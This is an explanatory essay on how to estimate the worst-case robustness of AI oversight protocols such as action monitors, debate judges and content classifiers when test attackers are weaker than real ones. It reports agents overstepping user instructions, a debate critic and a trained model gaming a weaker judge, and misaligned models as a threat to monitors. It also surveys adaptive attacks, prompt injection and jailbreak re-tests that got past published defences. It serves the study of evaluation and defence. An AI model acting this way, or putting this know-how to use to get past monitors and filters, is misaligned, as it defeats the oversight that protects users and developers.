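# Estimating the worst-case robustness of AI oversight when the test attacker is an imperfect model

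## What an oversight test measures when the attacker falls short

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which people or trusted models check, limit or judge what an AI system does. Developers usually attack a protocol before relying on it. A test attacker (a person, a program or another AI model) tries to get something harmful past the protocol, and the testers count how often that works. The attacker may rarely succeed because the protocol is sound or because the attacker missed its weak points. Estimating worst-case robustness means estimating how a protocol would fare against the most capable attacker it could meet, even though the attackers available for the test are probably weaker.

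### Three protocols and their attackers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that reviews a programming agent's actions before they take effect. The monitor is a second model that sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, and blocks commands that look destructive or exceed what the user authorised. It never sees the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it. The monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go, and 17% of 52 real cases in which a well-meaning agent had overstepped its instructions. It missed a smaller share of the synthetic attempts even though they look harder to catch, since many of them used disguise and the real agents were simply trying to finish the job.

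In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried this with human judges on scientific and technical claims outside their expertise, and accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The researchers prompted their debaters but did not train them to win, and training can matter a good deal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a model for mathematical solutions that a weaker judge model would accept. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its solutions got worse and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. Adding a critic trained to argue against the solutions kept the judge reliable for much longer, but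 only after the researchers also restricted the critic, which in early unrestricted runs had won on almost every problem by exploiting a bias in the judge. A judge's accuracy against debaters who have not trained against it therefore doesn't show how accurate it would be against debaters who have. The benefits of debate also depend on the critic's skill. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found gains in three of five pairings of models, the ones where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

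*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage filter that screens users' questions and a chatbot's answers for dangerous content. The first classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a second that uses more compute. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) sent 569,000 queries under a bounty programme. They found five attacks that worked on more than five of eight target questions, but none that drew answers to all eight in the detail an unprotected model would give. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal attacks on the same filter, with substantial effort and automated tools.

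Automated and model-based attackers stand in for skilled people mostly because large-scale human testing is expensive. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes human red-teamers as the most effective source of attacks fitted to a particular defence, but people differ in skill, and a model can repeat the same campaign against every new version of a protocol. Designers of a monitor or a debate are also worried about an adversary that is itself a model, perhaps a more capable one than any available at the time of the test. Control evaluations, which test safeguards against a possibly hostile model, face the same problem.

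### Worst-case risk and the attacker gap

A worst-case claim has to assume some limits on the attacker, because an attacker with no limits could switch the protocol off. A threat model sets those limits by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on a threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning systems against hostile inputs, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

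Let 𝒜 be the class of all attackers that the threat model allows, and let R(P, a) be the true failure rate of protocol P against attacker a, the rate that an endless run of trials would settle on. The worst-case risk is then

R*(P) = sup over a in 𝒜 of R(P, a).

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no attacker in the class exceeds. A plain maximum would not always do, since a large class may contain better and better attackers without a best one. Now take a test attacker â from the same class. Its failure rate R(P, â) is one of the numbers over which the supremum runs, so

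R(P, â) ≤ R*(P).

The difference R*(P) − R(P, â) is the attacker gap, and it is never negative. Testers do not observe R*(P) or R(P, â) directly. They estimate R(P, â) with the measured risk, R̂(P, â), which is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts in a finite test.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains that an ordinary test set gives an unbiased estimate of an image classifier's ordinary error, but error against one chosen adversary is "biased downwards" from the true worst case. The paper calls this gap, which comes from failures the adversary doesn't find, the model's "obscurity" to that adversary. Testers usually can't compute the gap because they would need the best attack, but the paper points out that they can reason about it in advance by asking whether the test would have found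 a failure if one existed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) similarly explains that the worst behaviour testers find in a language model by trying inputs is only a lower bound on its worst possible behaviour.

The convention for how much the attackers in 𝒜 should know comes from cryptography. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They count on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. For a monitor, that would mean an attacker who knows its instructions and its threshold for blocking, but not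 the random draw that decides which of today's actions a person will audit. Keeping the instructions private may well slow a real attacker down, but it is a weak basis for a safety claim because instructions leak, and an agent might work them out from what the monitor blocks.

Giving the attacker more knowledge or power enlarges 𝒜, which can raise R*(P) but never lower it. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, attackers who see its output scores, and attackers who see only its final output. They give all three a large computing budget, arguing that a defence which falls to a day's work on ordinary hardware is not secure in the cryptographic sense. With such a generous class, however, R*(P) may exceed what any real adversary would achieve. Che and colleagues defend severe tests by comparing them to the way engineers design buildings to bear several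 times their intended load.

### Three errors and their directions

Call the real adversary r. The number a developer needs is R(P, r), and the number the test delivers is R̂(P, â). The difference between them splits exactly into three parts:

R(P, r) − R̂(P, â) = [R(P, r) − R*(P)] + [R*(P) − R(P, â)] + [R(P, â) − R̂(P, â)].

The middle bracket is the attacker gap, the error from an incomplete search for attacks. This error can only make the protocol look safer than it is, and it can be very large. Nasr and colleagues tested stronger attacks on 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against inferring low risk from a failure to find any, particularly when red teams had limited access or resources.

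The error in the last bracket comes from small samples and can go either way. The monitor missed nine of 52 real cases, or 17%, and a standard 95% interval around that rate runs from about 9% to 30%. When a test records no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, so any sampling error makes the protocol look safer than it is. Rare failures are especially hard to detect by sampling. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a harm rate below which no passive benchmark of feasible size meets a given standard of evidence.

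The remaining bracket compares the real adversary, r, with the class 𝒜. If r belongs to 𝒜, the bracket is zero or negative, so R*(P) is at least as high as the adversary's success. If r lies outside 𝒜, the bracket can be positive or negative. The adversary may be clumsier than the class allows for, or it may have a route that the threat model left out, in which case its success can exceed R*(P). Testing attacks from inside 𝒜 cannot show which is true. Anthropic lists four sources of danger for its monitor: overeager agents, honest mistakes, hostile instructions planted by outsiders, and a misaligned model with goals of its own. The company tuned the monitor to overeagerness and mistakes because it had examples of those. The 17% is therefore little guide to what a misaligned model could do.

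A monitor's perfect score cannot show how much protection it adds if the test attacks almost never succeed without it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation in which an outside firm ran 72 scenarios with planted hostile instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against agents under the monitor. But the firm had optimised the attacks against a different model, and with the safeguards off they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average.

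An oversight test also needs a grader to decide which outputs count as failures. The grader is often another model, and it makes mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected recorded failure rate is the true failure rate times the grader's hit rate, plus the share of non-failures times its false-alarm rate. In the paper's example, two systems both fail 50% of the time and the grader is right on 80% of outputs from each, yet the recorded failure rates are 60% and 46%. Running more trials does not remove this bias.

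### Two protocols and a ranking that reverses

Suppose there are three types of attack, and the test attacker favours the first heavily.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Failure rate against the test attacker | Worst case | Attacker gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test attacker's attempts | 80% | 19% | 1% | | | |
| Missed by protocol A | 1% | 5% | 60% | 2.35% | 60% | 57.65 points |
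| Missed by protocol B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Protocol A's score is 0.80 × 1% + 0.19 × 5% + 0.01 × 60% = 0.80% + 0.95% + 0.60% = 2.35%. Protocol B misses 10% of attacks of every type, so it scores 10% whatever the mix. The test makes A look more than four times as safe as B. But an attacker who has noticed type 3 will use only that type, which A misses 60% of the time, six times as often as B.

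The comparison misleads even though both protocols faced the same attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that the threat model determines which quantity an attack success rate (the share of attempts or targets on which an attack succeeds) estimates, and that a comparison supports a conclusion only if that quantity is relevant to it. Here the question was about the worst case, but the test estimated an average over the attempts one attacker tended to make. That mix of attempts would have to change a lot to correct the ranking. If types 1 and 2 kept the same ratio to each other, type 3 would need to make up about 14% of attempts before A began to look worse than B.

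Running more trials with the same attacker gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. For protocol A, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 1.5 percentage points after 100 attempts and 0.15 after 10,000, but the estimate approaches 2.35% rather than 60%. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, states the general result that, for systems with discrete outputs, the success rate converges on vulnerability to the fixed family of attacks in the test as the sample grows.

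A careful tester could learn more from the same data by breaking the results down by type. In 10,000 attempts, about 100 would be of type 3, and A would miss about 60 of them, roughly a quarter of all its failures. The breakdown reveals this weakness only if the tester knows the types and the attacker uses type 3 at all. In a run of 100 attempts, there is more than a one-in-three chance that type 3 never comes up, and if the attacker's repertoire does not include it, it will not appear in a run of any length.

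Tuning a protocol against the test attacker widens the gap between its score and its worst case. If a team uses this attacker's score to guide improvements to protocol A, it will work on types 1 and 2, because cutting the type 1 miss rate by one percentage point improves the score by 0.8 points, while the same cut on type 3 improves it by 0.01. If the miss rates for types 1 and 2 drop to 0% and 1%, the failure rate against the test attacker falls from 2.35% to 0.79%, but the worst case stays at 60%, so the gap grows to 59.21 points. Even if the changes also happened to raise the type 3 miss rate to 80%, the score would still improve from 2.35% to 0.99%.

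This is why Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was once the strongest known. Testing with fresh attacks helps somewhat. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on its monitor. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tested it again with attacks it had held back. Anthropic reports that the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had missed before but missed about 2% of those it had caught, and that the miss rate over both sets together fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement therefore extended beyond the shared examples. However, both sets came from the same red team, and the monitor might improve less against an attacker with different habits. Anthropic also cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

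### One attack for all inputs, or the best for each

The worst cases of 60% and 10% assume an attacker who settles on a type of attack, or a mix of types, without looking at the task in hand. An abler attacker looks first and then chooses. Write f(a, x) = 1 if attack a beats the protocol on input x, and 0 if it does not. Then

max over a of [average over x of f(a, x)] ≤ average over x of [max over a of f(a, x)].

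The left side is the risk from the worst single attack, and the right side is the risk from an attacker who picks the best attack for each input. Suppose each of the three types of attack succeeds against protocol B on ten of 100 tasks. If all three succeed on the same ten tasks, being able to choose doesn't help the attacker, and the risk stays at 10%. If they succeed on three separate sets of ten, the attacker who chooses succeeds on 30 tasks, and the risk is 30%. The same reasoning gives a risk between 60% and 66% for protocol A. Protocol B still has the lower risk, but its worst-case risk may be three times as high even though the protocol hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the per-input figure, but note that the worst single attack often comes very close to it in practice.

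A real attacker can reach the per-input figure only by knowing which attack will work or being able to try them all. Someone probing a chatbot filter may have many tries and keep the one that succeeds. Anthropic's monitor limits failed attempts by returning the agent to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Repeating the same attack can also raise the chance of success. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison that allowed one method 392 tries per target and scored its rival on a single try. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance each time gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The threat model should therefore include the permitted number of tries, along with the attacker's knowledge and computing power. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) recommends that whoever acts on a red-team result state the adversary model, the test budget,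 and the attack pathways that the evaluation left out.

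## Published defences re-tested with stronger attacks

Testers can seldom measure the attacker gap, but a second test can show that it is at least a certain size. Suppose one team attacks a protocol with attacker â₁, and another team, under the same threat model, does better with attacker â₂. Neither failure rate can exceed the worst-case risk, so

R*(P) − R(P, â₁) ≥ R(P, â₂) − R(P, â₁).

When a second team attacks a published defence more successfully than the first, the improvement is a lower bound on how much the first test overestimated the defence's worst-case robustness. Researchers have made this comparison for dozens of defences, first in image classifiers and then in language models. Most of these defences are simpler than an oversight protocol, though some are filters that do much the same job as a monitor.

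### Image classifiers from 2018 to 2020

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change each pixel by a small fraction of its range, often up to 8/255 (about 3%). Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure.

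Most of these attacks use a gradient, which gives the direction in which tiny changes to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error. The attack takes a small step in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A defence can stop this by making the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and a different search would find them. For example, thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks a thermometer has reached. A tiny change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, so an ordinary gradient attack has no useful gradient.

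*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found gradient masking in seven. Some, like thermometer encoding, contained a step without a usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that a single gradient calculation pointed the wrong way, or passed the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. Attacks that allowed for these obstacles defeated six of the defences completely and the seventh partly. Thermometer encoding's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 50% to 0%.

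Both defences that held up used adversarial training, in which designers attack the classifier throughout training and teach it the right labels for the altered images. The better one, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had seemed to raise accuracy under attack to 80%, but this fell to 30% in the re-test, worse than adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the combined system against an attack that masking had weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one. A poor test attacker can therefore make a system look safer than it is, and can also make it less safe if the designers train against it.

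By 2020 nearly all designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against a particular defence. To check whether these tests were strong enough, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from three leading conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). They got past all 13 using only techniques already in the literature. The original designers had often borrowed an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without tailoring it to their own defence, or had stopped the attack too early. The table gives examples from both re-tests. The datasets and attack budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

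| Defence | Re-tested by | Robust accuracy first reported | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" images before classifying them | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | Athalye and colleagues | about 47% | 47% |
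| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

Some of the accuracy that remains under a stronger attack comes from the underlying classifier, not the defence. Mixup inference had seemed to add about 15 points, but its underlying classifier scored 42.5% without it, so under the stronger attack the defence added almost nothing.

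### AutoAttack and the limits of a standard test

When an attack is tailored to a defence, the results depend on the skill of the person tailoring it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove this dependence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Three of the attacks use gradients in different ways, and the fourth uses only the classifier's output scores. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Among the 49 without random components, robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The exception differed from its reported figure by 0.03 points, while in the worst case robust accuracy fell from 64.25%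 to zero.

The paper also explains how masking can arise by accident. Let z_i be the raw score a classifier gives to class i, p_i the probability it derives from the scores, and y the correct class. The gradient of the usual error measure, cross-entropy, is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i ∇z_i.

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient in this expression approaches zero. With two classes and a score difference of 10, 1 − p_y is about 0.000045, which is small but usable. Multiplying both scores by 100 reduces it to about e^(−1000), which a computer rounds to zero. The classifier's labels do not change, but the attack no longer has a gradient to follow. On one classifier with such extreme scores, an attack that followed this gradient left robust accuracy at 79.67%, while the four attacks together left it at 40.22%. Croce and Hein therefore added an error measure that does not change when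 the scores are rescaled.

Using a variety of attacks mattered as much as the strength of any one attack. On one classifier, another of the four attacks reduced robust accuracy to zero, but the cross-entropy attack left it at 89%, so a tester who used only cross-entropy would have reported a nearly perfect defence. The other two kinds of attack each also failed badly, leaving robust accuracy 59 and 70 points higher than the best attack did.

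Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, because an attack fitted by hand to a particular defence can be stronger. AutoAttack lowered the k-Winners-Take-All defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, while Tramèr and colleagues fitted an attack by hand to a version of the same defence and lowered it to 0.16%. They conclude that such adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that therefore lists two figures for each of more than 120 defended models: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has reached.

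For some classifiers, though, the standard test gives a figure very close to the true robust accuracy. One classifier of handwritten digits has a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the attacker gap is at most 0.64 points. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier has no such proof, but AutoAttack lowered its reported robust accuracy of 47.04% by only three points. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but adds that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against kinds of attack outside its training.

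### Checks that expose a weak attack

A tester without a second team can still compare attacks with one another. Extra access, time or freedom never lowers the worst-case risk, so if an attack with more of these does worse than an attack with less, the better-equipped attack was not the best available. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that follow from this reasoning, and the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues also recommends running attacks for more steps and from more starting points.

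An attacker with full access should not do worse than one without. The thermometer encoding paper reports that a full-access attack on its combined system left 80% robust accuracy. Images prepared against a different classifier, which should have been a weaker attack, left 67%. By the inequality above, the full-access attack had a gap of at least 13 points. The re-test later showed a gap of at least 50. Such a result usually means that the gradient is misleading, since the gradient is the main thing that full access provides.

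An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed. The error-correcting defence kept nearly 40% accuracy in its designers' tests when each pixel could move by half its range. That budget lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey square, and a classifier choosing among ten equally common classes can then be right only about 10% of the time, so the attack was plainly failing. The designers had cited the same curve as evidence against masking because accuracy fell as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite because accuracy did not fall to zero. A success rate that stays flat as the budget rises is a related warning sign.

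Putting more effort into an attack should not reduce its success, and past some point should stop increasing it. If one large step beats many small ones, or random guessing finds errors that a gradient attack misses, the gradient attack is getting stuck. If success keeps climbing with more effort, the original test stopped too soon. The original tests of the ensemble-diversity defence mainly used ten-step attacks, and reported accuracy under attack was 48%. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which further steps made no difference. Three repeats of the attack brought it to 7%. They needed a different kind of attack only after these changes, and it brought accuracy to 5% and, after a few repeats, to zero. The plateau at 10% was therefore the limit of adding steps to one attack, and other attacks could still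 lower accuracy further.

An adaptive attack should clearly beat attacks that ignore the defence, so comparing the two is a way to check it. For Mixup inference with an adversarially trained classifier, the two kinds of attack did about equally well. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the adaptive attack did not suit the defence, and confirmed this from the source code.

Passing all these checks is weaker evidence than failing one, because they compare attacks only with each other and not with the best possible attack. An attacker that overlooks the same weakness at every level of access and effort will still produce orderly results, as the attacker in the earlier example who never tries type 3 would against protocol A. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects to the habit, among designers of randomised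 defences, of treating the absence of the five warning signs as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. The signs do not cover every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues cautioned when they proposed them.

Asymmetrical adversarial training is the clearest example. Its designers tested a simple defence with a sensible adaptive attack, there were no warning signs, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to survive. But the attack's objective rewarded some changes that did not help to fool the defence. Correcting this lowered measured robustness from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other. Tramèr and colleagues argued that their corrected attack was close to the strongest possible because the defence and attack were both simple, and because doubling the steps and using ten starting points lowered robustness by only one more percentage point.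 They acknowledged that, without a proof, this was a judgement.

### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the move from images to language made every part of this work harder. An image attack has a fixed limit on how much it can change each pixel, and it succeeds if the model gives the wrong label. An attack on a language model can use any text, and it succeeds if the output is "harmful", which people judge differently. Text is made of discrete units, so gradients can't guide an attack through tiny changes, and automated searches have a vast space to cover. Automated attacks were much better than people at finding the worst case for image models, but people were still better at finding it for language models when the paper was written.

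Scoring is also difficult because many of the models that judge attacks count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also fool both the defence and the judge, so that testers record a real failure as a success for the defence. In the extreme case, a defence that uses the testers' own judge to block outputs would score perfectly by definition. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first. Rando and colleagues mention a contrary view, that blocking a harmful behaviour may be simpler in principle than classifying images, because the behaviour is unwanted in every context.

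Several of these checks are less useful for language models. There is no pixel budget to raise until the attack is certain to succeed, and random text will almost never find a weakness. The comparison between full and limited access still applies, but gradient attacks on language models are so unreliable that an attacker working only with text may well do better. That result reflects the general state of the tools, so it doesn't point to a fault in one particular test as it would for image classifiers. It is still useful to increase the attacker's effort and to compare adaptive attacks with ones that ignore the defence.

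### Twelve language-model defences

In the largest re-test of language-model defences, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Others aim to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The researchers drew on four families of attack. One estimates gradients through the text, another trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning on its successes, a third has a model propose and refine candidates in an evolutionary search, and the fourth uses human attackers. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand because automated attackers sometimes learned to raise the score without actually succeeding.

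Three defences change the instructions that the model receives. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against the third, RPO, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case tested, and the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier work on image models, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed and only training against freshly optimised ones helped.

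Four more defences are separate models that screen text for attacks, which makes them the closest of the 12 to a monitor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, three of them missed at least 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, missed 71%. The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel hides a test phrase from the attacker. Its designers reported almost no misses, but the reinforcement-learning attack got past it every time. MELON runs the agent a second time on a hidden task and compares the two runs. An attacker who knew nothing of MELON succeeded 76% of the time with one model, and an attacker who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. A test that assumed MELON would stay secret would have understated the risk by at least 19 percentage points.

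The researchers also ran the search attack on four models, with and without each of seven defences against prompt injection, and compared it with a fixed attack from the benchmark. The table gives the results for two of the models, both from 2025.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
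| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so a test using that model and attack would have given a perfect score to a defence that did nothing. When the search attack succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, out of 800 allowed. The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks that the filter made impossible by deleting necessary information, which may be why one of them is higher than the figure for no defence. PIGuard was the most robust defence, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared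 with 74% without a defence.

### The human contest

For the fourth family of attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges paired an agent with a task that participants had to make it carry out. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but were not told which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

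On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack had tried, people collectively succeeded on all of them and the search attack on 69%. If the threat model allows for that many people, the search attack fell short of the worst case on these scenarios by at least 31 points. These results don't show that a typical person is the better attacker. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios, and while the best of them succeeded on 75%, the other two did worse than the search attack. The crowd also had up to several hundred independent tries at each scenario, while the search attack had a single run without restarts. The researchers expect that repeated runs would have helped it considerably.

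The share of submissions that succeeded is a much worse guide to worst-case robustness. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it, though the filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. The contest rewarded shorter attacks, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting trimmed versions, and the success rate probably depends heavily on how many people did this. On one model, only 0.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded, but for a worst-case estimate it matters more that any succeeded at all.

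### Other re-tests, and whether the comparison is fair

Smaller studies found similar results. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, re-tested eight defences for agents and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, re-tested a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. Its designers had reported that one well-known automated attack never succeeded against it in some settings. Derya and Sunar adapted that attack to the defence and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. Recalibrating the defence did not stop the attack. Against a fuller version, which also tries to correct the model's behaviour, the highest success rate was 30.7%.

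A worst-case test should use whichever attack suits each defence best, since a real adversary who knows the defence will do the same, although re-testers may still be choosing weak defences to test. Choosing the best result can mislead when a defence behaves randomly, since with enough tries an attack may look successful by luck. Athalye and colleagues guarded against this in two of their re-tests by also applying a stricter standard, under which an image counted only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten. Defences that faced different attacks cannot be ranked on these results, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures that way.

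Selection bias is a more serious problem. Athalye and colleagues largely avoided it by testing every defence at one conference that claimed, without proof, to withstand a fully informed attacker. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that had passed review at a leading conference and that each illustrated a different idea, and they published results for all of their initial selections. Nasr and colleagues wanted a wide range of techniques but gave no sampling rule. They also left out defences that have an agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Their success against all 12 defences they tested therefore does not mean that all defences fail. In the broadest sample, 36 of the 49 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested lost no more than ten points. Many of those 36 used some form of adversarial training, which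 earlier re-tests had already failed to break.

Selection matters less for the narrower question of how far to trust a designer's own test. Reviewers at leading conferences had accepted many of these defences on the strength of such tests, and a low reported failure rate did little to distinguish defences that later held up from those that failed. The same caution applies to defences that re-testers propose themselves. Derya and Sunar offer a replacement for JBShield and report that their best attack on it, which uses full knowledge of how it works, succeeds only 7% of the time and takes 13 times as much computation. They designed both the defence and the attack, and most of the overturned results also came from researchers testing their own defences.

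## Games in which the best attack can be computed or learned

A re-test shows that the first attacker fell short, but it doesn't measure how far short the second one fell. In some two-player, zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a computer can work out the best possible attack on a given strategy. Researchers can then measure exactly how far a weaker attacker falls short of it. The player under test stands in for the oversight protocol, and the opponent stands in for the attacker.

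### Best responses and exploitability

A strategy is a complete plan of play, including the probabilities with which a player picks each move. A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and that a win earns one point and a loss costs one. An attacker's average gain per round is then

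- with rock, −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1
- with paper, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
- with scissors, −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2.

The best response is to play paper every time. An attacker that knows only rock and scissors averages at most −0.1 points a round, however it mixes them. It loses over any long run of rounds, so the tester reports that the player is safe. The attacker gap is 0.4 points a round.

The value of a game, v, is what the attacker gains on average when both sides play as well as possible. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero, because either side can guarantee a draw on average by choosing evenly. Exploitability is how much a best response gains beyond that value, which is 0.3 for this player. If u(P, a) is attacker a's average gain against P, then

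exploitability of P = [max over a of u(P, a)] − v.

If the attacker scores one point each time an oversight protocol fails and zero otherwise, the maximum is the protocol's worst-case risk, and v is the risk that would remain under the best available protocol.

Two bounds hold in any such game:

min over P′ of u(P′, a) ≤ v ≤ max over a′ of u(P, a′).

The left side is the gain that attacker a is guaranteed against every possible protocol. An attacker who always plays rock is guaranteed only −1, since paper beats it every time. The right side is the gain of a best response to P, here 0.3. A fixed attacker therefore gives a lower bound on the game's value, which limits how good any protocol could be, but it does not limit the losses of the protocol under test. Playing P against a gives only u(P, a), a lower bound on P's worst-case loss. An upper bound requires an exact best response or a proof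 that covers every attacker.

Playing the game perfectly doesn't make someone a good test attacker either. An attacker who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability can never be exploited, but gains none of the 0.3 available against the flawed player. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tested a nearly unexploitable strategy against a badly flawed program in two small games. The strategy won 87% of the available winnings in Liar's Dice, but only 30% in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker.

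### Exact best responses in limit poker

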